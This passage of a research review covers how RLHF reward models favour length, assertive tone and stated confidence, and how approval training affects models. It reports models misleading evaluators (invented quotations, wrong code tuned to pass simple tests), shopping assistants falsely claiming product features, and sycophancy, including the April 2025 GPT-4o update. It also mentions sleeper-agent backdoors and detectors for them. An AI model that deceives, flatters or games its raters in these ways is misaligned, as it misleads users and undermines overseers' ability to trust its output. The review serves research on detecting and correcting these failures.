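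Fein and colleagues tested for a related effect by measuring how typical each answer was of a particular language model's writing, compared with other models. The correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings. Some reward models therefore score text slightly higher when its style is familiar.

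### Assertive tone

Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and another group to rate the same answers for overall quality. A refusal to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the request lowered it much less, so a rater's overall score is a weak guide to whether an answer is true.

Hosking and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers marked errors reliably by adding hidden instructions for models to respond cautiously or authoritatively. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves, excluding refusals.

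| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The individual percentages are rough, since the researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction. They also knew what they were testing. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers missed so many in the authoritative ones.

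Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Training on such scores could therefore make a model more assertive than its accuracy warrants. Hosking and colleagues found that, at the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, a Cohere model trained on preference scores without reinforcement learning. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways. Command 52B still shows that a model can score well while sounding less assertive.

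Reward models also favour directness. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". An evaluator that can do the task should rank direct right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained against such a reward model would earn more reward by dropping the hedge, even when the uncertainty is justified.

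### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stated confidence by adding random confidence scores to otherwise identical answers. One copy ended with a score between 7 and 10, the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. When the chosen answer had the low score and the rejected answer had the high one, the reward models also picked the rejected answer much more often than before.

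Preference-trained models also report higher confidence. Leng and colleagues asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference training but bunched near the top afterwards, with both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. Ordinary preference data rarely contains numerical confidence ratings, so the reward models may be extending a general bias towards confident language to numbers.

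How confident language affects readers depends on whether the confidence is justified. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. The researchers then matched the wording to the probability that the model internally assigned to its answer, so that an explanation sounded doubtful when that probability was low. Readers' estimates moved closer to the model's real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Removing confident language altogether would have denied them this information about how likely an answer was to be right.

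### Corrections to the reward model

The simplest way to correct for length is to subtract points for it. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on two of their three datasets because the reward stopped rising. On RLCD, the average answer shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated raters preferred the penalised model's answers to those from standard training only 44% of the time.

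They also tried balancing the comparisons by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers fell from 257 tokens to 148 and the simulated raters preferred them 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's agreement with raters fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation between length and reward hardly changed. Another method added pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different prompt, which trained the reward models to account for relevance. This roughly halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT without reducing agreement with raters on any dataset.

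Some researchers instead build reward models that score length and quality separately, so that the policy can train on quality alone. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which attempts to separate the two often overcorrected and led to poor results downstream. Their own correction needs no retraining. They average the reward model's internal activations over wordy right answers, subtract the average over concise right answers to the same questions, and treat the difference as the direction that represents wordiness. They then remove the component along that direction from each new answer's activations before the model computes a score. This lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging,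 but it could not reduce agreement with users' mistakes without side effects such as less agreement when users were right.

For stated confidence, Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One trains the reward model further, so that a high number raises the score of an answer that raters chose and lowers the score of one that they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during reinforcement learning:

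adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reward for the answer with its confidence statement removed, *m* is a running average of recent rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose *m* is 1.0. An answer with a reward of 1.4 earns 1.72 if the model claims 90% confidence and 1.08 if it claims 10%. An answer with a reward of 0.6 earns less at 90% confidence (0.28) than at 10% (0.92).

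Both methods reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the further-trained reward model lowered it by 6.44 points for Llama 3 8B and raised accuracy by 2.73 points, compared with an uncorrected reward model. However, neither method uses gold labels. An above-average reward is treated as a sign that the answer is correct, so if the polished answer about `round(2.5)` scores well, the correction will reward the policy for stating high confidence in it.

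CHARM's correction has a similar limit, because it adjusts the reward model to reproduce public votes, which brings it closer to human approval but not necessarily to correctness. Zhu and colleagues use Chatbot Arena ratings to predict how often one model should beat another (a model rated 100 points lower should win about 36% of comparisons). They shift the overrated model's reward scores by a constant until its win rate matches that prediction, relabel 20,000 pairs with the shifted scores, and train the reward model further on those pairs. RM-Bench accuracy rose by an average of 0.74 points across the five reward models, with the largest gain, 5.2 points, on chat questions for one model. Accuracy on mathematics barely changed, and on the hard pairs it fell for three of the five.

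Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with length penalties of different strengths. As the penalty increased, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. Average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to correctness, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes. A likely mechanism is that the penalty leads the model to drop hedges because they take up words, and the reward model scores the result highly. That would explain the rise in confidence, but not necessarily the loss of accuracy, which may have come from shortening the answers.

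### Telling bias from signal

Long, structured answers are often better, so a reward model corrected to ignore such features might lose useful evidence about which answers are right. Models often need to write out intermediate steps to get a problem right. In Leng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B before preference training solved 12% of GSM8K problems when it had to answer directly and 55% when it could reason step by step first. More elaborate language can also go with accuracy. When Hosking and colleagues checked answers themselves, they found factual errors in 18.6% of those in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language.

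The results of balancing the data fit either view. Afterwards, the WebGPT reward model could barely predict which answers raters had chosen, which may mean that length had carried real information. But if raters had chosen long answers because they were long, a reward model that stopped favouring length would agree with them less often without becoming any worse at judging correctness. On Stack, answers became both shorter and more popular, so the extra length was evidently unnecessary.

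One way to separate bias from signal is to vary a feature while holding correctness fixed, as Fein and colleagues did with wordy and concise right answers. A reward model is biased if wordiness alone makes it rank a wrong answer above a right one. Such a test does not show whether the feature is a useful clue to correctness among the answers a policy writes, or what the policy will do once the clue is gone.

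To find out what a correction to a reward model removed, a developer has to optimise against the model with and without the correction, then check the resulting answers against gold labels and track their other features. If accuracy rises and nothing else changes, the correction removed a bias. If accuracy alone falls, that suggests the correction removed real signal or was too strong. If accuracy falls while confidence or flattery rises, the policy has probably replaced one shortcut with another. Accuracy can also rise alongside a new bias, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

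Tests on a fixed set of answers cannot show how correcting a reward model will affect training, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Lamparth and colleagues proved this by constructing four starting models for the same reward model and the same correction. The scores on the fixed test set were identical in all four cases, but training produced a clean improvement in one, an improvement with a side effect in another, a substitution in the third and a plain loss in the fourth. The outcome depends on which answers the starting model tends to write, which the test set does not measure.

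Even a test on the right answers can mislead if it pools different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt, and there the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this bias was larger than their original length bias in either direction. With one reward model, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

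Varying the strength of a correction helps show whether it is too strong or removes useful information. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured and whether the answer it chose was correct. For one reward model, deleting the whole confidence component raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, deleting the whole component lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, whereas deleting half left it unchanged. The second model's preference for confidence evidently contained information about which answers were right.

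Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published bias corrections and found none with enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias cleanly. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. For another twelve, researchers reported an improvement after optimisation but did not track the other features that might have changed. For the rest, they did not measure quality after optimisation. For tasks with an answer key, a developer could fill these gaps with a few more runs and measurements. For advice or open-ended explanation, someone would first have to establish which answers are right, and quick human ratings would bring back the preferences that the correction is supposed to remove.

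## Experiments on whether human-feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing

A biased reward model does not always produce a misleading language model. The language model may exploit the bias in ways that people notice, or it may gain enough real skill to make up for it. Testing this requires people to judge answers from the same model before and after training, on questions with known answers. In the best-known experiment of this kind, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues found that training made wrong answers much more convincing while barely changing accuracy. Critics later discovered that, in the reading half of the experiment, the reward model never received the text the questions were about, and the language model received only a small part of it. Researchers now disagree about how much the result shows about ordinary training.

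### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined each correct answer. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A Python program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its exercise.

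The models were small: Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. Both first learned to imitate sample answers. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to optimise them against three training rewards, two for reading and one for programming:

- The task-specific reading reward was a model that had learned from 8,525 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- The general reading reward was a model that had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena.
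- The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward was a simple rule because no large enough set of human verdicts on programs existed. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers based the rule on whether a program passed two easy tests. The rule's scores correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Results on the full set of tests correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49, so passing two easy tests predicted approval better than being correct did.

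For the final judging, the researchers hired 35 people to evaluate reading answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students with Python experience to evaluate programs. They had started with 45 and 20 candidates respectively, and dropped those who did badly, cheated or simply agreed with the model during practice. Reading evaluators had the full passage and three minutes per answer, which is enough time to read about a fifth of an average passage at 250 words a minute. Programming evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Evaluators didn't know which model had written an answer and never saw the same question twice.

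The study covered 250 questions per task. To measure the false positive rate, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise the rate could have changed simply because the two versions failed on different questions.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
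| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly moved in any of the three runs. After task-specific training, reading evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

After training, evaluators accepted more wrong answers but not noticeably more right ones, so they had not simply become more agreeable. The table allows a rough check. Approval counts all the answers evaluators accept, while the error rate counts the wrong answers they accept and the right answers they reject. Subtracting the error rate from approval therefore leaves the right answers accepted minus the right answers rejected. This difference fell by 9.6 points in the task-specific run. If about half the answers were right both before and after training,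 the share of right answers that evaluators accepted fell by roughly ten percentage points. In the programming run, the difference hardly changed, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs.

Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific run, 76% in the general run and 90% in the programming run, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the results. With only ten programmers, however, the last result just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049). People also tried at least as hard when evaluating the trained model. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

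### How the trained models misled evaluators

The reading model invented evidence even before training, but its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, they were more convincing. On a question about funding open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases, the trained model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who looked them up. It also argued more consistently. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which was an easy mistake to spot.

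The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The evaluators' tests were not used in training, so the model had learned something general about passing simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet was easier to reject because its error was in a short, clearly separated function.

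Training also made wrong programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more branching. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which these programs often passed. The trained model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded reading answers only if they were right and programs only if they passed every APPS test. On 160 of the original questions, correctness rose and approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, increased far less than in the main runs. The reading model got no reward for its explanations and wrote unconvincing ones, so evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Programming evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs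 were correct.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activations. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when the prompt contained a trigger. Their detector did little better than chance on the human-feedback model. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish U-Sophistry from I-Sophistry, in which researchers induce misleading behaviour on purpose through prompts, training data or rewards. The model may have misled people without any internal marker of deceit, but the detector may also have been too weak to find one.

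### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task with the general reward model and got a result similar to the original, with training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model supplied with the original code already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

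Chandna and colleagues traced this to the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story's length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o's answer was no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. To check GPT-4o's reliability, they had it answer the questions from the full stories, and it was right more than 90% of the time. This shows that it could do the reading task, but not that it was always right about missing information.

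The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both received the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific model was also trained on the human verdicts without the story. Without it, a reward model can separate right answers from wrong ones only through indirect clues, such as how coherent the argument sounds. The policy usually couldn't identify the right answer either, so it could raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess. In the original general run, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, roughly what guessing between two options would give.

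Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with several changes. They gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2, which can take in at most 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1 8B. The policy now had to reason before choosing an answer, instead of answering first and explaining afterwards. The new prompts also described a checker that labelled each quotation as verified or unverified, so that the reward model could discount invented ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training reward rose with it.

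To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain depended on the text. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original set-up, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information entirely explains why reward originally rose while accuracy fell. The new model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but the researchers changed both together, so they cannot tell which. Flat accuracy is also compatible with Wen and colleagues' main finding that approval rose while correctness barely moved.

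Chandna and colleagues did not run a human study, so nobody knows whether the rerun changed how convincing the wrong answers were. Even if a model is right 72% of the time, its wrong answers could still be persuasive, and evaluators might accept a larger share of them than before. The rerun tested only the training reward and accuracy, in one of the three original settings. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reward, although they expect it to have the same problem. Their computing budget was limited, and each full-text run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

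Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model either, but they found that its training code also cut off text, at 384 tokens. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded this limit, which also applied to the programs the model wrote. The limit may have rewarded dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. But Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming effect.

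### Realism and intent

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, published on 1 December 2025. They defended the realism of their setup by saying that common reinforcement-learning software cuts off long inputs and that many companies, unlike the largest laboratories, cannot afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article. Earlier debate experiments using the same reading data had also limited what judges could see.

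Chandna and colleagues objected that judges in that earlier work had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. They also pointed out that the original paper does not mention the missing text. An appendix table does omit the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it. Readers therefore could not tell from the table what each model received.

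The dispute over intent is about what "unintended" means in U-Sophistry. Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately used flawed rewards to create a "model organism", a system that researchers build to study a problem under controlled conditions. They had not prompted the models to deceive people, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, a reward that a model can exploit does not make the resulting deception intentional, because by that standard every use of a crude metric would count as intending deception. Chandna and colleagues thought the set-up pushed the models towards persuasion so strongly that it resembled I-Sophistry.

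Both descriptions of the rewards can be true. The researchers did not ask for misleading arguments, but their reading set-up left the policy with little else to improve. But the original paper made the stronger claim that the behaviour emerged from standard, innocuous practice, which would mislead a reader who takes that to mean training with the relevant text available. Fluri has since co-written a more general criticism with Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026). *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* argues that many studies in this field need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

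The human results still describe what happened. Evaluators had the whole passage, unlike the reward models, and they accepted many more wrong answers after training. The reading experiment therefore shows that optimising against a judge who cannot check an answer can produce arguments that also fool people who can only partly check it, but it does not show that the same happens when the judge used in training has the evidence.

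But judges often lack the evidence. A reward model that scores an answer about a drug interaction or an obscure court case often has only the prompt, the answer and whatever it learned in training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on user ratings has already had this effect in deployed products. They object that this experiment gives little information about how strong the incentive is in standard RLHF with hired raters.

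The programming result has a different weakness. The reward was based on each program's actual behaviour when run, but only on the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward to match their evaluators' habits, so the model unsurprisingly learned to satisfy both the reward and the evaluators. The result is still useful because real developers often accept code after a few simple tests. No published study appears to have repeated either human evaluation without the truncation.

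### Shopping assistants that say yes

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence from a simulated shop, in which an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees the prices, and the assistant also has a table of features. Liang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the assistant on 10,000 comparisons. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and stood in for the human rater. It chose the conversation it preferred before learning whether the product it had bought met its needs.

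Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then measured how this training changed the assistants' claims. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without caring whether it is true. In each test, the customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the assistant's table listed it as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent or left it unspecified. The figures show how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

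| Assistant's information | Llama 3 8B, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

Before training, Llama 3 8B was about seven times as likely to say yes when the feature was present as when it was absent. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a customer could learn very little from a yes. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating still rose to over 80%.

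Wrong claims could come from confusion, so the researchers compared each claim with the model's "internal belief". They estimated this by asking a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability that the model gave to each option. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where *r* is the correlation between the belief, a number from 0 to 1, and the claim, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If claims follow beliefs closely, the index is near 0. If they are unrelated, it is 1. A systematic liar, who always claims the opposite of what it believes, also scores near 0, because lying consistently requires keeping track of the truth.

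Suppose a model gives five statements a 90% chance of being true and another five a 10% chance. If it asserts only the first five, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts four of the five doubtful ones, *r* falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, even though its beliefs have not changed.

In the shopping experiment, training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistants had stopped reporting the facts more than they had lost track of them. This conclusion depends on treating multiple-choice probabilities as beliefs, a common but indirect method. Comparing the assistants' claims with the feature tables does not require that assumption, and it also shows that the claims matched the facts less closely after training.

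They also looked for four kinds of misleading language. Unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) increased most, but empty rhetoric and vague "weasel words" also increased. One customer needed an OLED television, but the table did not specify the panel type for two of the three sets. Before training, the assistant pointed this out. Afterwards, it said that those two sets "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which implies that they are OLED without saying so.

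These language counts are less reliable than the feature claims. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the responses, and people who labelled a sample agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). o3-mini's labels matched the majority human view in 70% to 90% of cases. On two other sets of prompts, about consumer advice and politics, the four kinds of language increased by about 4% to 10%, far less than in the shop setting where the models had trained.

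### Feedback after the outcome

Liang and colleagues also used the shop for a cleaner test of whether the judge's information matters. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), they trained other assistants in the same way, except that simulated customers learned whether the product met their requirement before giving feedback. An assistant could no longer gain by raising false hopes, because the outcome depended on the product, not the assistant's claims about it. In theory, the method works even if the simulated outcomes are partly wrong, as long as the assistant's sales talk cannot influence them.

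The researchers scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of purchases fell, eventually below zero. With feedback after the outcome, both rose.

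The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from a Llama 3 8B model trained in one of these two ways. The participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy and again after finding out whether the product was suitable.

| Result for human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
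| Average real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. Because the study did not include an untrained model, it shows how the timing of raters' feedback affects a model, not how much human-feedback training changes it overall. The study also used only ten shopping scenarios with prepared responses, and the training feedback came from simulated raters. However, the two assistants differed only in what their raters knew, whereas Chandna and colleagues had changed the model and prompts as well as the text.

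Other work supports the idea that a judge needs the right evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a language-model judge that looked for errors in answers, with and without the source material. All of the judge's gain in finding errors came from seeing the source. When the system that had written the answers received reports from a judge that had not seen the source, it did worse than it had at the start on two of three datasets. Giving the judge a wrong but plausible document of the same length raised false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

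Some questions cannot be settled by consulting a source. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a small model to argue about moral questions, using rewards from an automated judge. The model learned a prescriptive style that made it more decisive elsewhere, but its judgement did not improve. On arguments written by people, the judge's overall preferences had agreed most often with its preferences about rhetoric, which predicted people's preferences least well.

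A judge also has to be able to use the evidence. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested automated judges that work out their own answer before reading the one they are grading. This gives them an answer to compare against, but it helps only to the extent that they can do the task themselves. People have the same limitation. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers checked statements about what a piece of code should guarantee. They were much better at recognising correct statements than at catching incorrect ones. Those who caught an error took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who missed it. Overall, programmers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

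## Flattery and agreement in models trained on approval

People often reveal what they believe when they ask a question. A user might write, "I'm fairly sure `round(2.5)` gives 3 in Python. Is that right?" A model that says yes will please this user more than one that says no, at least until the user runs the code and gets 2. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Unlike a long or assertive style, sycophancy depends on who is asking. The same model would also agree with a user who expected 2, and it would be right. A sycophantic model is therefore only as accurate as its users on the questions where it defers to them.

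### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the first detailed account of how human preferences contribute to sycophancy. They first tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. All five judged a poem, argument or mathematical solution more favourably if the user claimed to like it. The assistants also abandoned correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

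Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a regression to predict the human choice from these features. It predicted correctly on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

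Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. These results leave open whether raters favour agreement or truthfulness when the two conflict.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. They compared three replies to a user who stated one of them: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing argument that the user was right. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored agreement above the bare correction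 95% of the time, partly because the bare corrections were so unhelpful. Some were little more than "that doesn't seem right to me". The reward model usually scored the explained correction above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging a reply to someone else, so the experiment shows how well outsiders recognise a convincing falsehood, not how much people enjoy having their own beliefs confirmed.

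### When optimisation increases agreement

Sharma and colleagues then optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model, with mixed results. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, users' suggestions influenced the chosen answers less, and fewer answers repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, these repeated mistakes became more common, and feedback depended more on what the user claimed to like. The same reward model may have had opposite effects on the poem mistakes because the starting models and prompts differed. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

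Even where optimisation reduced sycophancy, a better reward model would have reduced it further. In another test, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. A perfect judge, which always prefers a truthful answer if there is one, would have left about 25%. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

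*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when training should increase agreement with false beliefs. The result is the covariance condition described earlier, with agreement in place of accuracy. Light optimisation increases agreement if the starting model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its corrections. If the model knows the facts well enough that it almost never agrees with the mistake, training has very little agreement to amplify.

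The gap in reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average of these log-odds is positive exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, and positive when they lose most. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are bad answers that win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. The log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the good answers and −4.60 for the bad ones, which gives a weighted average of −0.09, so light optimisation makes agreement slightly less common. Stronger optimisation makes agreement more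 common, because it removes the bad answers and the remaining agreeing answers still outscore the corrections. With a penalty weight λ of 1, a model that started out agreeing half the time would agree 57% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements received a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As *n* grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so an average over all questions could hide a rise in sycophancy on a large minority of them. The 30% to 40% figure is only a rough guide to ordinary training, because the researchers told the model which side to take and it might not write such answers unprompted.

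They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement at its level before training. They prove that, of all policies that do not increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know which of the users' beliefs are false and to recognise agreement reliably, including agreement implied by what an answer leaves out. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the policy can learn to exploit those as well.

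### Paid annotators and users

Companies usually pay annotators to compare answers, but they can also collect free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. User ratings seem more likely to reward agreement. A paid annotator who knows Python can mark down a wrong answer about `round(2.5)`, but the user who asked the question may believe the answer that agrees with them is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to believe the mistake in the prompt.

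Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model normally has no information about which annotator will rate its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. When users do the rating, their messages contain clues about them, and training can teach the model to respond to those clues.

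The two groups are not always distinct. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, paid annotators rated answers from their own conversations with the models. The mild preference for agreement in that dataset may therefore partly reflect the annotators' preference for having their own views confirmed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On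 Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

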